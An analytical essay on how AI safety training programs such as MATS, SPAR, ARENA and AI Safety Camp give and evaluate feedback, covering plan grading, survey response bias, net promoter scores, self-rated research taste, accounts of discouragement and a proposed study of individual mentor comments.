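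### Plans and extensions in 2026

MATS appears to have replaced the 20/40/40 rubric. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, an unsigned MATS analysis from the same set as those on applications, reports that the winter 2026 cohort wrote a "Final Research Plan" under a new, broader rubric. The analysis gives reducing AI risk as an example of what the new grades may capture.

Even the plan may no longer be a fixed requirement. An older MATS FAQ listed it as required. In January 2026, MATS told applicants that the first of two milestones had "in the past" been a project proposal or research plan, and that the second was now a poster at the symposium. For the January 2027 cohort, MATS writes that participants "traditionally" submit a plan. Current participants would do better to ask for the rubric before writing than to rely on the old split of points.

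MATS also now arranges funding for extensions, which removes one reason for the old design. Participants who wanted an extension used to have to find their own funding midway through the program, so a plan that doubled as a grant application saved them work.

The same unsigned analysis compares plan grades with mentors' ratings and with later publications. It uses rank correlations, which run from –1 to 1 and are near 0 when the two rankings are unrelated.

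| Cohort | Grades and mentors' ratings | Participants compared with mentors' ratings | Grades and having published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 0.23 | 72 | 0.08 |
| Summer 2025 | 0.11 | 98 | –0.03 |
| Winter 2026 | 0.06 | 86 | 0.04 |

The commentary calls the correlations with publications "generally positive", but they are too close to zero to show a relationship. It also describes the correlation with mentors' ratings as weakening, but that could be chance, since the first figure is based on 72 people and has a margin of error of about ±0.23. The safe conclusion is that the grades predicted mentors' opinions poorly in all three cohorts.

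This doesn't prove that the graders were wrong. Mentors' ratings are flawed too. MATS found that a mentor's scores for different skills mostly rise and fall together, as if each mentor had one general impression. Graders who see only a document might notice a weak theory of change that a mentor who likes the participant overlooks. The most recent cohort has also had little time to publish. But the data so far don't show that the grades measure anything valuable that mentors miss. The analysis recommends keeping the plan, because it makes participants think their projects through, but not using the grade in place of the mentor's view.

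In January 2026, MATS based extensions on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the milestones, in which reviewers and participants don't know each other's names. This protects participants from reviewers' favoritism, though in a small field the topic often reveals the author. Anonymity doesn't make it safer for participants to admit doubts in their plans.

According to MATS, about 75 percent of participants continue, and the program accepts about 80 percent of those who apply to continue. If both figures describe the same cohorts, roughly 94 percent of participants apply. Most people in a current cohort therefore probably expect a decision on whether they can continue, and mentors and graders should assume that participants read every comment with that decision in mind.

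### SPAR's reports and Demo Day

*Program Overview*, SPAR's fall 2025 schedule, lists a midterm report, a final report and a poster session as the three things a team works toward. The mentor directs the team and so is the natural reader of its reports.

A midterm report is useful only if there is time to act on the reply. SPAR (2024) set its spring 2024 deadline for the report at April 12, more than five weeks before the first projects could finish. A separate "midterm feedback report" followed on April 15. It's unclear from the timeline who wrote it, but three days is a good target for replying to a report. MATS participants could wait until the end of the program.

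SPAR's reports also matter less to a participant's prospects than a MATS plan does. After the three months, continuing is optional, and many mentors and participants agree to keep working together. A participant who hopes to continue still has a reason to please her mentor, but no committee ranks her report against others. SPAR could make candor easier by asking in the midterm form what the team would change if it started the project again.

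Demo Day, where teams present posters and short talks, is much more public. SPAR (2025) opened the May 2025 event to everyone and advertised more than 45 projects, a number that grew to over 90 by December. The audience includes organizations that hire or train researchers, such as METR, which tests what AI models can do. A career fair takes place on the same day.

Visitors' questions are the main source of comments there. Visitors haven't seen the project before, so they are good at noticing unclear claims, but someone who stays five minutes can't check an experiment. SPAR's prizes for the best posters and talks probably favor projects that are easy to explain. In December 2025, SPAR announced the winners at the end of the day's program, right after the career fair. A judge who gave each of 90 projects three minutes would need four and a half hours, so unless judges read the posters beforehand,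 they have to go largely by first impressions.

Teams that don't win a prize learn almost nothing from the result. A team whose probe failed on new texts may also prefer to show only the one dataset where it worked when a possible employer is nearby. SPAR could reserve one prize for the most informative negative result, which would give teams a reason to present their failures. It could also ask each judge to leave one written question on every poster they visit.

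### ARENA's final projects

ARENA has usually ended its course with a capstone, a research project of about a week that builds on the taught material. Staff guide participants while they work. The project doesn't affect admission, which is decided before the course, and can't lead to an extension, because ARENA doesn't offer one.

That makes it the easiest of these occasions for admitting a mistake. Suppose Ines spends her capstone testing whether her first probe works on a second set of texts, and it fails. A teaching assistant can go through the failures with her that afternoon and suggest reading the 20 texts on which the probe was most confidently wrong. A week is too short to do much about what she finds, but she can describe the failure in her SPAR application, which includes a question about how she would test an idea. Explaining why a test failed is a better answer to that question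 than describing a success she can't explain.

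## Finding out which feedback helped and which discouraged people

Teaching assistants and mentors seldom learn how their comments affected participants. Programs try to find out through surveys, usually in the last week, and the answers are fairly consistent about what people value in a mentor. But organizers rarely ask about particular comments, and participants who quit because of criticism don't take the survey.

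### What participants said about their mentors

Rocket and colleagues report that participants in the winter 2023–24 cohort of MATS rated their mentors 8.1 out of 10 on average. Of the 61 people who answered a question about the most valuable part of the program, about 23 (38 percent) chose mentorship, about 19 chose the other participants, and 15 didn't choose anything.

Rocket and colleagues also grouped participants' comments by how much value the mentor had added. Most complaints near the bottom were about mentors who weren't around. The participant whose mentor knew the project only in outline put her in the lowest group, yet called her brilliant, encouraging and supportive. That participant got the missing advice from another participant and a research manager. The participant whose remote mentor offered short weekly calls got emotional support and useful introductions, but almost no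 help with the project. Encouragement apparently didn't make up for a mentor who wasn't following the work. Mismatched expectations also hurt, as when the mentor wanted only code and the participant noticed too late.

The most satisfied participants had mentors who answered questions quickly, gave good advice on direction, and encouraged the team while letting it make real decisions. One of these mentors also helped write the paper, and another dealt with tensions in the team. Some moderately satisfied participants wanted more mentoring. One called the mentor's time extremely valuable and wished for more of it, and another would have liked career advice but admitted not asking for it.

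These comments don't prove that frequent contact causes good research. Mentors probably reply faster to participants whose projects are going well, and those participants have more reason to be pleased. Still, MATS found a similar pattern when it surveyed alumni of its first four programs in 2024, reporting that the mentors who gave less value generally had very little time or less mentoring experience. Of the alumni, 72 percent rated mentorship as the most valuable part of the program or a significant portion of its value, and 82 percent said the same of their peers.

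In summer 2023, 61 percent of participants estimated that at least half of the program's value came from their mentor. Rocket and colleagues published some of the estimates with comments that show what participants had in mind.

| Share of value credited to the mentor | What the mentor did |
|---|---|
| 90% | Talked through the research and noticed slight misconceptions |
| 70% | Gave a lot of time, explained how he thinks about research, and steered the participant away from less promising work |
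| 50% | Discussed the research at length, advised on direction, and got the team more computing power and access to models |
| 20% | Mostly listened, then reviewed the paper and arranged an outside review |
| 10% | Came up with ideas and objections the participant would have missed |

The last row is odd, because mentors are supposed to raise objections the participant would have missed. Many people who credited their mentors with a small share still rated them highly. They also valued the cohort and the researchers they met in Berkeley, so a low percentage may mean only that everything else was good. Participants who would otherwise have worked at an AI safety organization credited their mentors with a larger share, perhaps because they already had the contacts that newcomers came for.

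The percentages are also rough. Nearly the same comment, praising help with everything from linear algebra to the direction of the research, appears once with 65 percent and once with 40 percent. MATS may have listed one comment twice. If two teammates wrote it together, they had the same mentor and experience but put its value 25 points apart.

AI Safety Camp (AISC) collected feedback from 21 participants after one of its first editions, in which teams prepared online and then met for ten days. When asked whether they would recommend the camp, 20 of the 21 gave it 4 or 5 out of 5. Average ratings were much lower for the online preparation (3.33) and the process of generating research topics (3.19), the stages when teams most needed criticism of their ideas.

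One team received detailed and very helpful comments from three advisors. A participant on another team said the interview had led them to expect more support from senior researchers than they got. Someone working on AI strategy found it hard to get advice from anyone. Several participants wanted more structure, such as small compulsory deliverables or a higher bar for topic proposals before people voted on them. One participant argued that every team should have a research question before anyone joins it, since many topics only described an interesting area. Another liked working independently, without organizers managing the team.

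An organizer who looked only at the recommendation score would have missed all of this. An interviewer can also easily fix the complaint about the interview by saying, "You may get comments from a senior researcher, but some teams don't."

When ARENA asked its January and February 2026 cohort what was the most valuable thing they had gained, 14 of the 29 mentioned machine-learning skills, 12 connections and 12 the confidence to take on technical work. That confidence may have come partly from teaching assistants who explained things patiently, but it could equally have come from finishing five weeks of hard exercises.

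On SPAR's website, *Research program for AI risks* includes a participant's testimonial praising a mentor who was "involved in the trenches with us from the beginning". This fits the comments from MATS, but SPAR chose its testimonials to attract applicants, so they can't show how many of its mentors work this way.

### What a net promoter score measures

MATS often reports a net promoter score, which companies use to measure customer loyalty. Respondents say how likely they are to recommend something, normally on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 (promoters) minus the percentage who answer 6 or lower (detractors), so it runs from –100 to 100.

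The winter 2023–24 cohort gave MATS a net promoter score of +74, so at least 74 percent answered 9 or 10 and at most 13 percent answered 6 or lower. The previous cohort's score was +69. Nobody in that cohort answered below 6, so its detractors all gave exactly 6, which most people would consider lukewarm approval.

A net promoter score can differ a lot from the average rating. In summer 2023, participants gave Alignment 201, a discussion-based course on AI safety, an average of 6.8 out of 10, which seems acceptable, but its net promoter score was –18. The coaches of summer 2023 and the research managers of the following winter received the same average rating but net promoter scores of +28 and +23. An organizer should publish how many people gave each answer, as AI Safety Camp did, so readers can calculate any measure they want.

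Small differences in score between cohorts mean little. If p is the share of promoters, d the share of detractors and N the number of answers, the standard error of the score is √((p + d − (p − d)²)/N). If 78 percent of 56 respondents are promoters and 4 percent are detractors, the score is +74 with a standard error of about 7 points, so the increase from +69 to +74 could easily be chance.

The question also covers more than feedback. A participant may recommend MATS because it paid for housing and introduced her to future colleagues, even if her mentor never read her work. The summer 2023 cohort gave the program a score of +69 and its mentors only +29. A program that wants to know about its feedback has to ask about it separately, preferably in plain words. One respondent to the early AI Safety Camp form pointed out that one question was whether teams had had enough support, but the explanation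 below it was about whether organizers should have done more, so the meaning of a "no" was unclear.

### Who is missing from the surveys

Between 56 and 61 of the 63 participants in the winter 2023–24 cohort answered each main question. This is a very good response rate, but there are larger gaps elsewhere.

Exit surveys leave out rejected applicants. In fall 2025, SPAR accepted 13 percent of the people who applied to one or two projects and 33 percent of those who applied to six to ten. Most people whose ideas a SPAR mentor read were therefore rejected, and many of them had no other contact with the field.

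Surveys of a whole program can also miss people who drop out. In TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline by Meeting People Where They Are*, 19 people answered the questions about the course's impact, the same number that finished. The survey probably missed the two who didn't finish, and they may have been the least motivated to continue in AI safety.

Optional questions attract an even narrower group. In summer 2023, Rocket and colleagues asked participants to compare MATS with what they would otherwise have done. Only 17 of the 60 answered, and all 17 said their time would have been less useful without MATS. The other 43 may have agreed, but busy or disappointed people are less likely to fill in an extra form.

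Those who do answer have reasons besides gratitude to be generous, such as hoping for an extension or a reference. They also know that the program depends on donations and that the next cohort could lose its places if ratings are poor. The program's staff then decide which comments to publish. MATS did publish unflattering ones, and its reports are much more detailed than those of most programs. But it also ended its alumni analysis by asking for donations, and the published quotations probably lean in the program's favor.

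### Ratings of research taste

MATS also asked the winter 2023–24 participants to rate their own skills at the beginning and end of the program. For research taste, a 1 meant needing significant guidance on direction, a 5 meant being able to tell when they were stuck but not necessarily being able to find a better direction, and an 8 meant typically finding and pursuing good directions independently. The average rating rose by 1.35 points, slightly less than half the distance from 5 to 8, though some people's ratings fell.

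A lower rating at the end is hard to interpret. Participants couldn't see their earlier answers, so some may just have picked a slightly different number. Rocket and colleagues suggested that others had discovered how much they didn't know. A 61-year-old writer with a doctorate in AI described this in a comment on *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*. The writer had joined the camp to help design a role-playing game about alignment, felt much less knowledgeable by the end, and considered this "a sure sign that I learned a lot". Someone else who felt the same drop might conclude that research isn't for them.

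Ratings can also rise when people have learned little. Someone who begins the program with low confidence may raise her rating by two points after learning little except that the other participants are also confused. No program has a comparison group that would show how much ratings rise without mentoring.

ARENA tried a partial remedy in early 2026 by asking participants at the end of the course how accurately they had judged their own knowledge five weeks earlier. Roughly equal numbers said they had overestimated it, underestimated it or been about right. A program can go further and ask people to rate their starting level again. Suppose Ines gave her research taste a 6 on the first day of MATS and a 5 on the last day. If she now thinks she started at 3, she believes she has improved by two points, and the apparent drop is no cause for concern. The second rating of her starting level may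 be too low, though, because memory is unreliable and people who have worked hard for ten weeks like to think they have improved.

Mentors rated the same skills halfway through the program, giving participants an average of 7.2 for research taste, 7.4 for technical depth, 6.9 for knowledge of the field and 7.0 for theory of change. Rocket and colleagues compared these scores with the midpoint between each participant's first and last self-ratings. Mentors tended to rate participants higher than participants rated themselves, and the difference was clearest for depth and breadth of knowledge.

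Participants may underrate themselves because they see all their own mistakes, while their mentor sees a tidy summary once a week. If so, some are more discouraged than they need to be. But mentors may also rate people they chose themselves too generously, and after the previous cohort Rocket and colleagues warned that mentors have different standards. The averages don't show whose ratings are more accurate.

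In either case, it would help participants to know what their mentors think. If Ines gives herself 4 for research taste and her mentor gives her 7, the mentor should tell her and explain why, perhaps with "You dropped the averaged score last week before I brought it up." She can check that against what happened. If she gives herself 8 and her mentor gives her 5, she needs to hear it in week 5, while she can still do something about it. MATS already has the mentors' ratings by then, so passing them on would take a few minutes per person. But sharing the ratings might make mentors more generous, so MATS should then stop using them to judge its own success.

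### Accounts of discouragement

Very few people have written publicly about feedback that put them off AI safety research. The clearest account is a comment in MATS's alumni survey, which asked whether the program had harmed any of the outcomes people had reported. One person wrote that the experience had been slightly negative overall, making them feel they had no place in the AI safety community and slowing their involvement. They wondered whether this realization was for the better, and added that it wasn't only MATS's fault.

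The person didn't explain in the comment what made them feel this way. A mentor may have dismissed an idea, the other participants may have seemed much more capable, or several job applications may have failed afterward. Each cause would call for a different response, and MATS couldn't tell from a two-line comment which one was needed.

The other criticisms in that survey were mostly about lost time. One person thought the research proposal and a five-minute talk had taken quite a bit of time away from research, another said leaving for MATS had slightly hurt their relationship with their PhD supervisor, and a few thought they would have become better engineers elsewhere. Many alumni answered "no" or praised the program.

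A participant in one edition of AI Safety Camp similarly told the organizers that they regretted joining because they could have learned more by doing other things. The organizer who reported this took it seriously, but was convinced that the camp did much more good than harm because alumni regularly said how useful it had been. However, organizers mostly meet alumni who stayed in the field, so they are less likely to hear from people who left after a bad experience.

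The early AI Safety Camp form asked whether another participant had had a large negative effect on anyone's experience. To protect privacy, the camp left out some of the answers and published a neutral summary that identified no one, which was the right decision in a group this small. Public reports seldom mention harsh treatment because a description specific enough to be useful would often reveal who was involved.

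The published surveys contain many comments about absent mentors but almost none about harsh ones. Nanda himself reported that participants find him fairly blunt. One of the frankest accounts by a participant comes from Boyd Kane, who described weekly meetings as often a little soul-crushing but enjoyed the program and recommends it. *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* says Kane usually worked from about 9 a.m. until 11 p.m. or midnight, with breaks, and found this surprisingly sustainable. A participant who couldn't sustain such hours would be much less likely to write advice for the next cohort. In the winter 2023–24 survey, eight of 56 people said they had worked too much.

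*Let's Talk About Impostor Syndrome in AI Safety*, by a psychotherapist who works with people in the field, says that impostor syndrome, the persistent feeling of being less capable than others believe, is quite common there. The therapist blames the field's high standards and an influx of talented newcomers that it can't absorb. Therapists mostly meet people who are struggling, so this account can't show how common the problem is, but it does show that some people struggle without appearing in any program's report.

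People who overcame their doubts are easier to find. The blogger Deco, in *Deco's Quick Takes*, posted an account of two months of study under a heading about going from impostor syndrome to clarity, with thanks to ARENA and another course. Claude had edited the version under that heading, and Deco asked readers whether they preferred it to the original. AI editing may make such stories tidier than the experience was.

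A lack of complaints doesn't show that feedback rarely does harm. Even if none of 56 respondents reported harm, the true rate among similar people could be as high as about 5 percent, or six people in a cohort of 120. This estimate uses the rule of three, which puts the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval at roughly 3 divided by the number of respondents. The rule assumes that harmed people are as likely to answer as anyone else, and they probably aren't.

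ARENA's early 2026 participants became slightly more confident that AI safety was the right field for them, from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10, but ARENA noted that the course might have the opposite effect on others. Losing confidence isn't always bad, since a participant who finds out in five weeks that she dislikes research has saved herself years. But it is bad if someone leaves because of one careless remark about a project that a more patient critic would have helped her fix.

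### Arb Research on AI Safety Camp and MATS on its alumni

Two larger evaluations looked at what happened to people after their programs. AI Safety Camp's organizers commissioned one from the consultancy Arb Research, which published it in early 2024. MATS carried out the other itself.

| | Arb Research on AI Safety Camp | MATS on its alumni |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | Consultants hired by the camp | MATS staff |
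| Method | Asked former participants about the camp and tracked what they did next | Survey in early to mid-2024 |
| People covered | Former participants it could reach or trace | 72 alumni, 46 percent of the first four programs |
| Main result | Roughly 5 to 10 percent plausibly became AI safety researchers who otherwise wouldn't have | 78 percent were doing alignment research, in a job or independently |

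Arb tried to count only people who joined the field because of the camp, while MATS counted everyone doing alignment research, including people who would have done it anyway. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, which came after the ones in the alumni survey, 24 percent of participants expected that without MATS they would have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and another 13 percent expected that they would have done it with one. MATS did ask alumni whether their publications would have happened without the program, and 78 percent said they possibly or probably wouldn't have. But "possibly" is a weak claim, and people rarely know what they would have done otherwise.

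MATS's sample leaves a lot of room for error because roughly 85 of the about 157 people who had attended the first four programs didn't answer. The true share of alumni doing alignment research would be 36 percent if none of those 85 were doing it, and 90 percent if all of them were. Neither extreme is plausible, but alumni who had left the field had less reason to answer a survey about their progress in it.

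MATS, to its credit, later published a correction that hints at this. It had reported that 1.4 percent of respondents, or one person, worked on making AI systems more capable. Three alumni of the full program eventually gave this answer, but two of them first filled in the survey in September 2024, too late to be counted in the statistics. Two people are too few to prove much, but in surveys generally, those who answer late often resemble those who never answer.

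Arb was more independent, though not completely. Its director left the work to an evaluator with no connection to AI Safety Camp, but another member of the team had taken part in early editions. The camp's organizers paid for the assessment while running the ninth edition without funding, and they said they would not run a tenth unless they got funding. One of them rightly told readers to be skeptical of the assessment and pick apart its reasoning.

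An organizer also asked Arb to interview the camp's most successful alumni about how much the camp had mattered to them. Such interviews make sense if a few people account for most of the camp's value, but they leave out people who stopped, and successful researchers may overrate the place where they started. The records could also understate the camp's results. One alumnus recalled that a research grant that grew out of the camp was missing from the lists until he told the organizers.

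Neither evaluation isolates the effect of feedback. Arb counted participants who became researchers, but someone may become a researcher because of a friend they met at the camp. MATS came closer by asking alumni to rate mentorship separately from seminars, peers and other parts of the program, but mentorship includes introductions and references as well as criticism. Neither evaluation can show whether blunt comments helped more than gentle ones, or whether either drove anyone away.

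### Following comments instead of programs

A better study would start by recording individual comments. At the end of each weekly meeting, the participant would write down the comment that seemed most important, as close to the mentor's words as possible, and what she planned to do about it. The mentor would separately write down the comment they most wanted her to remember. This would take each of them about two minutes. If the two comments didn't match, the program would already have found a misunderstanding.

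Three weeks later, someone outside the program would ask the participant:

- What did you do because of this comment, and what happened?
- Would you have found the problem yourself, and how soon?
- Did the comment make you more or less keen to continue the project?
- Did it change whether you want to work in this field?

The three-week delay matters because participants often can't judge a comment on the day they hear it. Suppose Ines hears "I'd think a bit more about the setup" in one meeting and "All your lies follow an instruction to lie" in a later one. She might rate both meetings 8 out of 10, and might even prefer the first because it was more pleasant. Three weeks later, she would report that the first comment led her to add a ninth dataset and the second led her to replace her training set. An exit survey would have combined the two into one rating of her mentor.

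Two researchers who don't know what happened afterward would then classify each comment. They would record whether it named a specific problem, suggested a test, or was harsh, and whether it was about the method or the direction. A cohort of 60 people over ten weeks would produce about 600 comments from each side. If 50 percent of specific comments and 30 percent of vague ones led to a useful change, about 90 independent comments of each kind would be enough to detect the difference reliably. But comments from the same mentor resemble each other, so the study would need several times as many, and two cohorts would be safer than one.

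This still wouldn't prove that the wording caused the result, because good mentors may both speak more precisely and choose better projects. To test a simple change, a program could show a random half of its participants their mentor's ratings halfway through, with a sentence of explanation, and show the others theirs at the end. It would then compare how the two groups rated themselves in the last week and whether they wanted to continue. With 60 people, the experiment would detect only a large effect, around 0.7 standard deviations. Three cohorts of 120 would lower that to about 0.3, and MATS could reach that number in a year.

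Mentors may become more guarded if they know someone is writing down what they say. The program should therefore promise that neither it nor any funder will see comments with names attached, and should keep the study separate from decisions about extensions and which mentors to invite back. Participants should be free to leave out anything personal.

The study should also follow people who left early and applicants who were rejected. Someone outside the program should call everyone who leaves early, since there will be few of them and each can explain a lot. There are too many rejected applicants to call them all, but a program could pick 100 at random, offer to pay them for ten minutes of their time, and try several times to reach each one. Sixty answers from that sample are more useful than 200 answers to a mass email sent to 2,000 people, because the 200 are likely to be those with the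 strongest feelings. The questions would cover what the applicants heard about their ideas, whether they applied again, and what they were doing six months later.

MATS has shown that following up with people is feasible. Half of the 36 people in its spring 2024 extension told it about their work five months later. But MATS had selected these people and supported them for months, and applicants who got a two-line rejection will need more persuasion to reply.

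Small programs could learn some of this at little cost by surveying each other's participants. For example, someone at ARENA could call the people who left SPAR, and vice versa. A person who wouldn't tell her former mentor that a remark made her quit might tell a stranger who has no say in her next application.
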